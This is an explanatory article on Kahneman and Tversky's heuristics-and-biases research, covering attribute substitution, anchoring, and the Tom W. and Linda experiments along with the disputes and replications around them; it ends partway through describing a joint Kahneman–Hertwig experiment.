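# Attribute substitution and anchoring in intuitive judgement: the heuristics-and-biases experiments and the disputes over them

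## Background: heuristics, attribute substitution and anchoring

The heuristics-and-biases programme is psychological research on how people judge probabilities, frequencies and quantities under uncertainty. Two Israeli psychologists, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, began it in 1969. They held that people often answer difficult questions using heuristics, which are simple mental procedures that often give good answers but sometimes give systematically wrong ones. They used "bias" to mean a systematic deviation of judgements from a stated standard, such as the true value or a rule of probability. Two especially influential ideas from the programme are attribute substitution, in which a person answers an easier question in place of a hard one, and anchoring, in which a person's estimate shifts towards a number or impression they encountered beforehand.

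### From a survey of experts to the 1974 article

In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman traced the work to a seminar he taught at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Tversky came as a guest and described research at the University of Michigan on whether people are good intuitive statisticians. The Michigan researchers had answered with a qualified yes. The seminar participants debated this and settled on a qualified no, partly because Kahneman and Tversky, who had both taught statistics for years, still trusted findings from small samples too readily and collected too few observations in their own experiments.

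They wrote a survey to find out whether other researchers had the same trouble. *Representativeness Revisited* (2002), by Kahneman and the decision researcher Shane Frederick, reports that 84 people answered it at professional meetings in 1969, several of whom had written statistics textbooks. The respondents greatly overestimated the chance that a repeat of a small experiment would give the same result. Most of them could have computed the right answers "on the back of an envelope", but they guessed instead.

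Over the next few years the two men invented questions, tried them on each other and looked for the answer that came to mind first, even when they knew it was wrong. They then gave the questions to other people and printed them in full in their papers, so that readers could catch themselves making the same mistakes. Kahneman thought this did much to win over philosophers and economists. But questions chosen because they trip people up, though useful for studying how judgement works, are a poor measure of how often it fails in ordinary life.

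The main findings appeared in the journal *Science*. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under uncertainty*, described three heuristics.

Representativeness is how closely a person, event or sample resembles the typical member of a category. People who use it as a heuristic judge probability by that resemblance. When told that Steve is shy, tidy and fond of detail, they think he is more likely to be a librarian than a farmer. They overlook that farmers far outnumber librarians. Kahneman later put the ratio at more than 20 male farmers for each male librarian in the United States.

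Availability is how easily instances of something come to mind. Kahneman and Tversky noticed themselves using it when they wondered about the divorce rate among professors at their university and tried to recall divorced colleagues.

The third heuristic was anchoring, in which people start from an initial value and make a final estimate that is too close to it. In the best-known demonstration, the initial value came from a wheel of fortune.

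Judging probability by resemblance leads to predictable errors because resemblance does not reflect some factors that affect probability, such as sample size. Tversky and Kahneman told undergraduates about two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and the other with about 15, and asked which recorded more days in a year on which over 60 per cent of the babies were boys. Of the 95 students, 53 answered that the two would be about the same, and the rest split evenly between the two hospitals. The correct answer is the small hospital. If boys and girls are equally likely, it would record roughly 55 such days a year and the large one roughly 25, because the proportion of boys varies more in small samples. But "60 per cent boys" resembles the general population equally well in either hospital, so a person who judges by resemblance would consider it equally likely in both.

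The article illustrates how a heuristic produces a bias with an example from vision. People judge the distance of a mountain partly by how sharp its outline looks. The rule has some validity, since within any one scene the farther objects do look more blurred. But people overestimate distances on hazy days, when everything looks blurred, and underestimate them on very clear days. The same rule explains both the accurate judgements and the errors, and the errors show which rule people are using. Tversky and Kahneman meant to identify the heuristics of judgement in the same way, by the characteristic errors each one causes.

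### Attribute substitution

The 1974 article contained no general definition of a heuristic. In his Nobel lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, Kahneman (2002) conceded that he and Tversky had at various times called heuristics principles, processes and sources of cues. This did little harm while there were only three heuristics, each with its own description. Kahneman and Frederick gave a general definition in their 2002 chapter. By their definition, a person uses a heuristic when they set out to assess one property of a thing (the target attribute) but instead assess a related property that comes to mind more readily (the heuristic attribute).

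Suppose someone has to estimate the proportion of long-distance relationships that end within a year. They may respond as if asked whether examples of quick break-ups come easily to mind. The proportion is the target attribute, and ease of recall is the heuristic attribute that replaces it. The person then expresses the impression of ease as a percentage, as the original question requires, and normally does not notice the substitution.

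Attribute substitution requires three conditions. First, the target attribute must be hard to access. People can answer "What is your birthday?" or "Are you thirsty?" without a substitute. Second, a related attribute must be easy to access, either because people register it automatically, as they do similarity, size, mood and whether they like something, or because a recent event has brought it to mind. Third, the person must fail to catch the substitution.

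Accessibility, the ease with which a thought or impression comes to mind, depends on the display as well as on the mind. Kahneman gave the example of toy blocks stacked in a tower. A viewer gets an immediate impression of the tower's height but has to calculate the area the blocks would cover if laid flat. When the same blocks are spread out on a table, the viewer gets an immediate impression of their area but not of the height of the tower they could make.

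In 2000 the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West labelled two kinds of thinking System 1 and System 2. System 1 is fast, automatic and effortless, while System 2 is slow, deliberate and effortful, and can follow rules. On Kahneman's account, impressions arise through System 1, but a person always endorses a judgement, at least passively, through System 2. An intuitive error therefore requires both a misleading impression and a lapse in the checking that could have corrected it.

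Kahneman revised the mountain example on this point. The early account implied that relying on blur inevitably leads to bias. But people standing in a haze know that it is hazy and could allow for it, although they mostly do not.

Kahneman's prose sometimes encourages readers to picture "System 1" and "System 2" as two agents in the head. *Maps of Bounded Rationality* (Kahneman, 2003), a revised version of the lecture for economists, gives the talk of monitoring a more testable meaning. It predicts that disrupting deliberate thought affects people's answers. For example, people who are holding several digits in memory should make more intuitive errors, because checking takes effort and they have less to spare. Later experiments complicated this account. *Single-Heuristic Reasoning* (2023) reports that time pressure and memory load make the answers once credited to System 2 only slightly rarer,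 and that most people who give such an answer after a chance to reconsider had already given it the first time, so some correct answers are intuitive too.

A more basic worry about the definition is that a psychologist could explain almost any error afterwards by naming some easier question that the person might have answered. Kahneman acknowledged that there is no general theory of which attributes will be accessible, and that the list of possible heuristic attributes is endless. The idea becomes testable only when someone measures the heuristic attribute independently. Kahneman and Frederick recommended having one group judge the target attribute and a separate group judge the proposed heuristic attribute for the same items, then comparing the two sets of judgements. The Tom W. study, in which rankings by probability nearly coincided with rankings by resemblance, is the standard example.

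Even if the match is close, the respondents may have understood the question differently from the experimenter. Kahneman accepted this explanation for some questions. In one experiment, people's estimates of the probability that the home team would win each of 20 basketball games correlated .99 with ratings of the teams' relative strength, and it isn't unreasonable to read a question about who will probably win as one about who is stronger. He thought it far less plausible that educated people take "probable" to mean "similar".

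### Why anchoring needs its own evidence

Anchoring was one of the three original heuristics, but the 2002 definition excludes it because anchoring does not replace the property being judged with an easier one. Suppose someone is asked whether a river is longer or shorter than 6,000 kilometres, and then how long it is. They do try to estimate its length, but the anchor influences their judgement by, in Kahneman's words, "temporarily raising the accessibility of a particular value of the target attribute". A number near 6,000 becomes more likely to come to mind.

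Strack and Mussweiler (1997) had already questioned the label on other grounds. They suggested that anchoring is less a heuristic than an effect, a pattern in people's answers that still needs an explanation. They compared it to the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate a combination of two things as more likely than one of the two alone. Different heuristics can produce this fallacy. Through availability, people may judge seven-letter words ending in *-ing* to be more common than seven-letter words with *n* in the sixth place, because *-ing* words are easier to think of, even though all of them have *n* in the sixth place. Representativeness leads people to make the same kind of mistake about a woman called Linda because of whom she resembles.

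So a successful test of attribute substitution doesn't support anchoring, or vice versa. Evidence for substitution has to link judgements of the target attribute to judgements of another attribute. To demonstrate anchoring, an experimenter randomly gives some people a high number and others a low one, then compares their estimates of the same quantity. One measure of the gap is the anchoring index, the difference between the groups' median estimates divided by the difference between the anchors. If anchors of 2,000 and 6,000 kilometres lead to median estimates of 3,000 and 4,400, the index is 1,400 divided by 4,000, or 0.35. An index of 0 means that the anchors made no difference, and 1 means that the estimates were as far apart as the anchors.

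### What makes an answer wrong

The simplest standard for judging an estimate is the true value, which an experimenter can find by looking up the length of a river or counting the words in a text. Anchoring experiments can detect an influence without the true value. Two groups formed at random know about the same things on average, so if an arbitrary number makes their estimates differ, it has influenced at least one of them. The experimenter can't tell from the difference alone which group is further from the truth.

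Many of the programme's questions have no true value to look up, because the person in them is fictitious. Here the standard is a rule of probability. By the conjunction rule, the probability that two things are both true cannot exceed the probability that either one of them is true:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A)

The inequality holds whatever is known about the particular case, because P(B given A) is at most 1. The same logic applies to quantities. Michigan contains Detroit, so it must have at least as many murders a year, but Kahneman reported that the median estimate for Detroit was twice the median estimate for Michigan.

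Bayes's rule governs how evidence should change a belief. It combines the evidence with the base rate, which is how common a category is before anything is known about the particular case. In odds form:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

Tversky and Kahneman reported an experiment in which people read short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers, and gave the probability that each sketch described an engineer. Some heard that the group had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others heard the reverse. Suppose a sketch would fit 40 per cent of engineers and 20 per cent of lawyers, a likelihood ratio of 2. In the group with 70 engineers, it fits 28 engineers and 6 lawyers, so the probability that it describes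 an engineer is 28 out of 34, or 82 per cent. In the group with 30 engineers, it fits 12 engineers and 14 lawyers, so the probability is 12 out of 26, or 46 per cent.

The 40 and 20 per cent are invented, but for any sketch, the odds in the first group should be 5.44 times the odds in the second. In the experiment, the two groups gave essentially the same probabilities. People did use the base rates when they had no sketch, answering 70 and 30 per cent. When they read a sketch designed to be useless, about a well-liked and able man called Dick, they answered 50 per cent in both groups.

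Judging answers by these rules assumes that the question calls for them and that the respondent understood it as the experimenter intended. Some critics of the programme reject that assumption for several of its most famous problems.

### Reading the experiments

An effect size expresses the size of a difference on a scale that can be compared across experiments. The common measure, *d*, is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around their mean. If two groups differ by 10 points and the standard deviation is 20, *d* is 0.5. A variant, *g*, corrects for small samples. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. At 0.5 the groups still overlap considerably, and a person picked at random from the higher group has about a 64 per cent chance of scoring above one picked from the lower.

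Some experiments report a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. A correlation between group averages is usually much higher than one across individual answers, because averaging evens out the differences between people. A correlation near 1 between averages therefore doesn't mean that each person's answers followed the same pattern.

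Publication bias is the tendency for positive results to be published more often than null results, and it distorts the published evidence most when samples are small. Suppose many laboratories test an effect whose true size is 0.2 standard deviations, each using two groups of 20 people. A laboratory's result will be positive and statistically significant by the usual test only if it observes a difference of about 0.64 or more. If journals print only those results, every published estimate will be at least three times the true size, even if nobody has cheated. The researchers in the 1969 survey trusted small experiments too much, and many early experiments on judgement were small.

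Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. A researcher who has seen the data can often find a measure, subgroup or exclusion that makes a result look positive, and a public plan makes such choices visible. A large preregistered replication is therefore better evidence of an effect and its size than several small published studies with positive results.

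Successful replication of an anchoring effect may still be no evidence about its cause. Ten laboratories might repeat the river experiment and all find higher estimates after the higher anchor. People may start at the anchor and stop adjusting too soon, the anchor may remind them of facts that suggest a long river, or they may take the number as a hint from someone who knows the answer. All three accounts predict the same result, so ten more successes would not distinguish between them. An experiment that convinced people the number was random would test the hint account, which predicts that the shift should then shrink or vanish.

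## Tom W.: judging probability by resemblance

Tom W. is a graduate student invented by Kahneman and Tversky to test whether people judge probability by resemblance. A short sketch describes him as highly intelligent but lacking in true creativity. He likes order and tidy systems, writes dull prose with the occasional corny pun, and has little sympathy for other people. In *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), they asked people which subject Tom was likely to be studying, and compared the answers with other people's judgements of how closely he resembled the typical student of each subject. Thirty years later, Kahneman still considered the result the most direct evidence for attribute substitution.

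### Three groups and nine fields

Three groups considered the same nine fields of graduate study. The first group, 69 people who never saw the sketch, estimated the percentage of first-year graduate students in the United States enrolled in each field, which gave a set of base rates. The second group, of 65, read the sketch and ranked the fields by how similar Tom was to the typical student in each.

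The third group were 114 graduate students in psychology, who ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. They also learned that a psychologist had based the sketch on projective tests during Tom's last year at high school. These tests, in which a person responds to ambiguous material such as inkblots, had notoriously poor validity.

| Field | Estimated share of students (%) | Mean rank for similarity | Mean rank for likelihood |
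|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities and education | 20 | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| Social science and social work | 17 | 8.2 | 8.0 |
| Business administration | 15 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Physical and life sciences | 12 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Engineering | 9 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Law | 9 | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| Medicine | 8 | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Computer science | 7 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Library science | 3 | 4.2 | 4.7 |

A rank of 1 means most similar or most likely. The two columns of ranks are almost the same, with a correlation of .97. The correlation between judged likelihood and estimated base rate was −.65, so people tended to judge Tom more likely to be in the smaller fields. They ranked library science, the smallest of the nine fields, as more likely than law or medicine.

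The correlation was negative because Kahneman and Tversky had written the sketch to fit the less populated fields, not because people prefer rare outcomes. Kahneman later put the correlation between similarity and base rate at −.62. If Tom had resembled students in the largest fields, ranking by similarity and ranking by base rate would have produced much the same order, and the experiment could not have distinguished between them.

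### How much the sketch should have counted

A good enough description can outweigh a base rate. Suppose there are 1,000 graduate students, with 200 in humanities and education and 70 in computer science, in line with the first group's estimates. If the sketch fits a hypothetical 30 per cent of the computer scientists and 20 per cent of the humanities and education students, it fits 21 people in computer science and 40 in humanities and education. Tom is still almost twice as likely to be in the larger field, even though he is more like a computer scientist. By Bayes's rule, computer science becomes more likely only if the sketch fits its students more than about 2.9 times as often, because the other field is about 2.9 times as large.

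Someone who thought the sketch was that informative could rank computer science first without making a mistake. But when Kahneman and Tversky asked the psychology students how often a first choice among the nine fields would be correct if it was based on projective tests, the median answer was 23 per cent. For predictions based on what high-school seniors said about their own interests and plans, it was 53 per cent. By the first group's estimates, always choosing humanities and education would be right about 20 per cent of the time, so the students apparently thought the tests added very little. Yet more than 95 per cent of them ranked computer science above humanities and education.

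### What matching rankings can establish

Kahneman and Frederick later called this comparison of separate groups a heuristic elicitation design. It is a strict test because the prediction covers the order of all nine fields and could easily have failed. Nobody ranked the fields by both resemblance and probability, so the match can't come from people trying to be consistent.

The design also helps answer the complaint that "representativeness" is too vague to test. The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, a leading critic of the programme, made that complaint in the early 1990s. Kahneman and Tversky (1996) replied in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* that they did not need to define resemblance in advance because they could measure it by asking people.

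A correlation between averages is much weaker evidence about individuals than about the group. Suppose everyone in a similarity group ranks three fields 1, 2 and 3, while in the likelihood group half the people give the same ranking and the other half answer at random. The average likelihood ranks will be about 1.5, 2 and 2.5, and their correlation with the similarity ranks will be 1, even though half the likelihood group never considered similarity.

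The Tom W. averages are far enough apart to limit how much participants could have disagreed. Social science and social work had an average likelihood rank of 8.0 out of 9. Anyone who ranked the fields purely by size would presumably have put it second, and if more than about one person in seven had done so, the average could not have reached 8.0. But the averages don't rule out that some people made a small allowance for the size of the fields. Others may have reached the same order in another way, such as by asking what a person with Tom's tastes would choose to study.

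A second experiment in the 1973 paper examined individual judgements more closely. Participants read sketches of five ninth-grade boys, supposedly written by a counsellor after an interview, and ranked the same nine fields for each boy. The experimenters told one group that people like them made correct predictions from such sketches about 55 per cent of the time, and told another group that the figure was 27 per cent. By Bayes's rule, the second group should have relied more on base rates.

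The warning made people less confident but did not change their rankings. The second group gave their first choices an average probability of .56, compared with .70 in the first group. Even .56 was twice the success rate they had just been told. Kahneman and Tversky then correlated each person's average rankings with the base rates. The correlations averaged .13 in the first group and .16 in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

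The participants knew roughly how large the fields were. When asked about a student called Don, without any description of him, they gave rankings that correlated .74 with the base rates.

### Engineers and lawyers

Nobody told the Tom W. participants how large each field was, so they had to think of base rates for themselves. The engineer-and-lawyer problem, from the same paper, gave participants the base rate in the instructions. They read sketches supposedly drawn from a pool of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, or the reverse. One sketch described Jack, a careful and conservative father of four who enjoyed carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. Participants could earn a bonus for estimates close to those of an expert panel.

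Across the five sketches, the group with 70 engineers in the pool gave an average probability of 55 per cent that the person was an engineer, and the group with 30 gave 50 per cent. With about 85 people in each group, the difference was statistically significant, so the base rate had some influence, but far too little. If people answer 50 per cent for a sketch when the pool has 30 engineers, they should answer 84 per cent when it has 70.

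In *Presentation and Content*, Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988) questioned whether participants had any reason to use the base rate. The composition of a pool is relevant only if the sketch was drawn from it at random. A person who meets a 50-year-old man at a dean's birthday party would be unwise to guess his profession from national employment figures, because the guests are not a random sample of the country. Kahneman and Tversky had said their sketches were a random selection, but they had written them to fit a stereotype or, in Dick's case, neither profession. Participants who suspected this might have been right to disregard the base rate.

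To test the idea, Gigerenzer and his colleagues gave six sketches to 97 students at the University of Constance. About half the students only read that the selection was random. The others saw ten sheets of paper marked E for engineer or L for lawyer, in a ratio of three to seven or seven to three. The experimenter folded the sheets and shook them in an urn, and the student drew one. (All ten sheets in an urn carried the same sketch, so that every student would judge the same six people, but the students could not see this.)

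The two base rates produced answers that differed by an average of 9.8 percentage points among students who had only read about the selection and 17.3 points among those who drew the sheets themselves. For Dick, the difference rose from 1.2 points to 17.8. Gigerenzer and his colleagues also placed the answers on a scale where 0 meant ignoring the base rate completely and 1 meant using it as Bayes's rule requires. Drawing the sheets raised the average on this scale from .35 to .63.

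Even without the draw, the effect was about twice as large as in 1973. Gigerenzer and colleagues attributed this to their sketches, four of which were written by close friends of real engineers and lawyers and were therefore less stereotyped. Base rates should matter little when a sketch is nearly decisive. If a sketch fits 95 per cent of engineers and 3 per cent of lawyers, the correct probabilities that the person is an engineer are 99 and 93 per cent for the two pools. If it fits 70 per cent of engineers and 40 per cent of lawyers, the probabilities are 80 and 43 per cent.

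This is a good reason not to judge neglect by the raw difference between the groups. It does not overturn the 1973 result, because Kahneman and Tversky compared the answers for each sketch with what Bayes's rule required at that level of probability, and all five were closer to complete neglect than to Bayes's rule. It also cannot explain why people in both groups gave Dick the same 50 per cent probability, since his sketch gave no evidence either way. Gigerenzer and his colleagues suggested that people who have just read several stereotyped sketches keep attending to personality when they reach Dick's. In their own data, students who had only read about the selection used the base rate for Dick when his sketch came first and not when it came later. But only four students in each condition read his sketch first, and the pattern was not statistically significant.

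The students' accounts of how they had answered help explain the averages. Among those who had only read about the selection, 26 per cent reported using resemblance alone. Another 42 per cent said they started with resemblance and considered the base rate only if the sketch was inconclusive. About 22 per cent said they combined the two, and 2 per cent said they used only the base rate, which is the opposite error of updating too little. People can be wrong about how they reached an answer, but these reports broadly agreed with the numbers the students had given. On this evidence, about a quarter of the group substituted similarity for probability entirely.

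In a second experiment, Gigerenzer and his colleagues used football instead of professions. Students estimated the probability that a German team had won a particular match, given its number of wins that season and the half-time score. Football fans revise such estimates every week, and the students' answers were indistinguishable from those Bayes's rule would give. The researchers concluded that judging by resemblance is not an all-purpose strategy, and that whether people use it depends on the content of a problem and how they encounter it.

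### Underuse and total neglect

Gigerenzer (1991) wrote that base-rate neglect disappears when people do the random drawing themselves. He also dismissed the Tom W. result, arguing that participants had no reason to think Tom had been chosen at random.

Kahneman and Tversky answered both points in 1996. The instructions for the five ninth-grade boys had stated that the cases were selected at random, and people still ranked the fields by resemblance. In the urn experiment, the answers for all six sketches still fell short of Bayes's rule by roughly 6 to 16 percentage points. Several other researchers had found that participants underused base rates even when they drew random samples themselves, such as numbered balls from a bingo cage.

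They also cited an experiment by Gluck and Bower in which people learned about two diseases from 250 cases, with feedback after each one. One disease was three times as common as the other, but when participants later estimated how often each disease accompanied a given symptom, they answered as if the two were equally common. People may therefore fail to use a base rate even when they have experienced it directly.

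But Kahneman and Tversky also softened their position in the 1996 paper. In 1973 they had written that the Tom W. participants ranked the fields with no regard for prior probabilities. Now they summarised the research on stated base rates by saying that these are "generally underweighted but not ignored". They listed conditions that increase the use of base rates, including giving the base rate after the description, varying it from one question to the next and encouraging people to think like statisticians. They also used the term "base-rate neglect" for significant underuse as well as for complete disregard.

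That summary is fairly close to their critics' conclusion. Koehler (1996), in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, reviewed the literature and found that people almost always use base rates, to a degree that depends on the structure of the task and how they represent it. He argued that psychologists had been "oversold" on the fallacy. In a commentary, *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater*, Thomsen and Borgida (1996) found much of this persuasive but thought he might have overstated it. They also defended laboratory experiments and the use of Bayes's rule as a standard.

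Much of the dispute is about whether to compare people's use of base rates with no use at all or with correct use. An average of .63 refutes both the claim that people ignore base rates and the claim that they use them correctly. The stronger claim of 1973, that people consult base rates only when they have no description, does not hold as a general rule. People still often give a vivid description more weight than it deserves, by an amount that varies with the task. The experiments with stated base rates also leave the main Tom W. finding intact, because none of them explains why two separate groups, answering different questions, put nine fields in nearly the same order.

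### Replications

The best modern evidence on representativeness comes from a preregistered experiment published in 2024, in which 623 online participants answered nine problems from Kahneman and Tversky's 1972 paper on the heuristic. The original results replicated for eight of the nine. Those problems are about samples and sequences, such as the birth order of boys and girls in a family. The experiment supports the general idea that people judge probability by resemblance, but it did not test the Tom W. study or the engineer-and-lawyer problem.

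A replication of the 1973 paper is also under way. In *Representativeness heuristic in intuitive predictions*, Chan and Feldman (2024) plan to repeat seven of the 1973 studies as a registered report, a format in which reviewers assess the methods before data collection begins. The manuscript's results and its sample of 1,309 people are placeholders, generated from random data to show how the finished paper would look. No real results had come to light by early December 2026.

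## Linda: rating a conjunction as more probable than its part

The Linda problem is the best-known test of the conjunction rule, which is that two things together are never more probable than either one alone. Critics of the Tom W. study could argue about how much weight the base rates deserved, but the conjunction rule involves no such weighting.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described Linda as 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She had studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants ranked eight statements about her from most to least probable. One was that she is a bank teller, and a longer one was that she is a bank teller who is also an active feminist. Most ranked the longer statement as more probable than the shorter one.

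Suppose 1,000 women fit the description, 20 of them are bank tellers, and 15 of those 20 are active feminists. Then 20 women fit the shorter statement and 15 fit the longer one. The second count can never exceed the first, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. If all 20 were feminists, the two statements would be equally probable. The number of feminists among the other 980 women doesn't affect either count.

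### The rankings

Of 88 undergraduates with no training in statistics, 89 per cent ranked the conjunction above "bank teller". Training hardly helped, as 90 per cent of graduate and medical students who had taken statistics courses did the same, along with 85 per cent of doctoral students in decision science at Stanford's business school.

As in the Tom W. study, a separate group judged similarity. These 88 students ranked the statements by how closely Linda resembled the typical member of each class, and 85 per cent put "feminist" above "feminist bank teller" and "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller". That order is reasonable for similarity, because a feminist bank teller does sound more like Linda than a bank teller does. But the average rankings by probability were almost the same, with a correlation of .98. When Tversky and Kahneman left out the description and called Linda only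 "a 31-year-old woman", nearly everyone obeyed the conjunction rule.

Some participants saw only the conjunction or only its two parts, while others saw all three. Those who saw all three did no better, although Tversky and Kahneman had expected them to notice the overlap. In both versions, undergraduates gave the conjunction an average rank of 3.3 and "bank teller" 4.4, relative to the same five filler statements.

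Tversky and Kahneman used "conjunction fallacy" for cases where one person ranks the conjunction above its part, and "conjunction error" for cases where one group rates the conjunction higher than another group rates the part. Much of the later dispute concerns conjunction errors, which do not show that any particular person has broken the conjunction rule.

### Making the overlap obvious

Tversky and Kahneman then tried what they called "increasingly desperate manipulations" to get people to follow the rule.

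| Version of the problem | Participants | Preferred the conjunction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable of the two statements | 142 undergraduates | 85 |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 119 undergraduates | 82 |
| Rate "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" against the conjunction | 75 undergraduates | 57 |
| Choose which statement to bet on, for $10 | 60 undergraduates | 56 |
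| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 64 graduate students with several statistics courses | 36 |

They also showed 58 undergraduates two arguments. One was that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, and the other was that Linda resembles a feminist more than a bank teller. The second convinced 65 per cent of the students. Yet few people defended their answers once they had accepted the rule, and one said, "I thought you only asked for my opinion."

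Tversky and Kahneman's earlier report, *Judgments Of and By Representativeness* (1981), describes interviews with 36 graduate students who had taken part. More than two thirds said they had chosen the conjunction, gave similarity or typicality as their reason, and agreed on reflection that they were wrong. Only one claimed to have misread the question. The interviewers had just presented the argument for the conjunction rule, which may have encouraged the students to agree.

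The fallacy also occurs outside personality sketches. Tversky and Kahneman asked internists to rank the symptoms that a patient with a blood clot in the lung might have. On five problems of this kind, an average of 91 per cent ranked a rare symptom combined with a typical one above the rare symptom alone. At a forecasting congress in July 1982, one group of participants, most of them professional analysts, estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations would both happen that year. The typical estimates were 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for both events.

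### What people took the question to mean

An answer breaks the conjunction rule only if the person understood "probable" in a sense the rule applies to, read "bank teller" as including feminist bank tellers, and took "and" to mean that both things are true. Critics have questioned all three assumptions.

In everyday speech, "probable" can mean plausible or well supported. In *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) argued that the Linda problem encourages such a reading. Following the philosopher Paul Grice, they assumed that listeners expect what a speaker says to be relevant. Applying the conjunction rule does not require Linda's description, so participants may infer that the experimenter wants a judgement that uses it.

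Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the problem to 18 students in Munich, and 15 broke the conjunction rule. They then asked the students to explain "probability" to an imaginary participant who did not know the word. Only 7 of the 39 paraphrases were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 students who broke the rule gave no mathematical paraphrase. The most common paraphrase was "possibility", which does not justify the answer, because it cannot be more possible for Linda to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller. Paraphrases such as "correspondence" would justify it, but they were less common.

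Their second experiment is better evidence, because it changed people's answers. Before judging probability, some students in Salzburg rated how typical Linda was of each category. They then had little reason to read the probability question as another question about typicality. Violations fell from 88 to 59 per cent, and from 82 to 27 per cent among students who were thinking aloud. Hertwig and Gigerenzer concluded that the students now understood "probable" mathematically. But the students may have understood the word all along, and rating typicality separately may have helped them notice that they were about to give the same answer to a different question. Attribute substitution would also predict fewer violations in that case.

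Bets avoid the word "probable". The $10 bet on Linda reduced violations of the conjunction rule, but only to 56 per cent. In another test, Tversky and Kahneman described a die with four green faces and two red ones, to be rolled 20 times. Students chose a sequence and would win $25 if it appeared on successive rolls. Red-green-red-red-red is a better bet than green-red-green-red-red-red, because the longer sequence contains the shorter one and so can't win unless the shorter one does too. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65 per cent chose the longer sequence, whose larger share of greens makes it look more like the die.

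Hertwig and Gigerenzer repeated a suggestion that the players may have thought only the number of each colour mattered. Two greens in six rolls are about twice as probable as one green in five. This explanation does not apply to the bets in *On the reality of the conjunction fallacy* (Sides, Osherson and colleagues, 2002), because the statements used were unambiguously conjunctions. Sides and colleagues found the fallacy as often with bets as with questions about probability.

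The second assumption is that people take "bank teller" to include feminist bank tellers. Next to "bank teller and feminist", it may sound like "bank teller who is not a feminist". The longer statement could then well be more probable, since most bank tellers who fit Linda's description might be feminists. Tversky and Kahneman tried to prevent this reading by adding the phrase "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and violations fell to 57 per cent. The phrase may have caused a misunderstanding of its own, because merely mentioning feminism made the statement seem more likely. When separate groups rated the statements from 1 to 9, "bank teller" averaged 3.3, the "whether or not" version 3.9 and the conjunction 4.5.

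Hertwig and Gigerenzer reviewed other attempts to measure this misreading and estimated that 20 to 50 per cent of participants made it. In one of them, Dulany and Hilton asked 61 people afterwards what they had taken "bank teller" to mean. Of the 32 who had broken the rule, only 16 chose the meaning under which their answer was a mistake, which reduces the rate of clear violations from 52 to 26 per cent. However, people may favour an interpretation that justifies the answer they have just given. Misreading does not explain the internists' errors, since 60 of the 62 who were asked said they had taken each symptom to be one of the patient's symptoms and not the only one.

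In *A Different Conjunction Fallacy*, Bonini, Tentori and Osherson designed bets that discouraged people from reading "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist" and encouraged them to read "and" as requiring both parts to be true. People still often committed the fallacy. Misreading "bank teller" explains some of the very high rates in the original problem, but not all of the effect.

The third assumption concerns "and". A person who says "we invited friends and colleagues" usually means everyone who was a friend or a colleague. If participants count "bank tellers and feminists" this way, their total should exceed the number of bank tellers. This reading is more plausible for a phrase about groups than for the original sentence about Linda, and the die bets contained no "and". The psychologists Hertwig, Benz and Krauss nevertheless argued in 2008 that the ambiguity makes many apparent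 fallacies reasonable. Tentori and Crupi (2012) used the same procedure to check how people understood "and" in two new experiments, and their results contradicted that claim.

### Asking how many

People make this mistake far less often when they estimate numbers of people rather than percentages. Tversky and Kahneman found this themselves when they asked students about a health survey of men. One question was what percentage of the men had had a heart attack, and another was what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Of 147 students, 65 per cent gave a higher figure for the second question. When the students were asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25 per cent did. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that counting leads people to picture individual cases, so they see that one group lies inside the other.

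Hertwig and Gigerenzer thought the main reason was that "how many" has only a numerical meaning. They described 200 women like Linda and asked how many were bank tellers, how many were feminists and how many were both. None of 20 students broke the conjunction rule in one experiment, and 3 of 23 did in another. When the question described only Linda and did not give the number of similar women, 4 of 25 broke it. But 16 of 24 broke it when the question described the 200 women and asked for the *probability* that one of them, chosen at random, was a bank teller and the probability that she was a feminist bank teller.

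So the wording matters more than stating the size of a group. This does not refute Tversky and Kahneman's explanation, because a person asked "how many of these women" may picture a group even without knowing its size. Hertwig and Gigerenzer also estimated that about 30 of the usual 70 percentage points of improvement come from asking for estimates instead of rankings.

In these experiments, every participant saw the conjunction and its parts together. Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that this makes the overlap easy to notice, and that when separate groups judge the two descriptions, they still estimate more "bank tellers and active feminists" than "bank tellers". Ralph Hertwig repeated their test with 30 students in each group. Out of 1,000 women, the students estimated on average that 337 were "bank tellers and active feminists" and 132 were "bank tellers". With the clearer phrase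 "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement", the first estimate fell to 125, which removed the error.

### A joint experiment and its replication

Kahneman and Hertwig then agreed to test their disagreement together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) focused on the phrase "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement". Hertwig thought the added "are" would remove the ambiguity and therefore the error, while Kahneman predicted that the error would remain.

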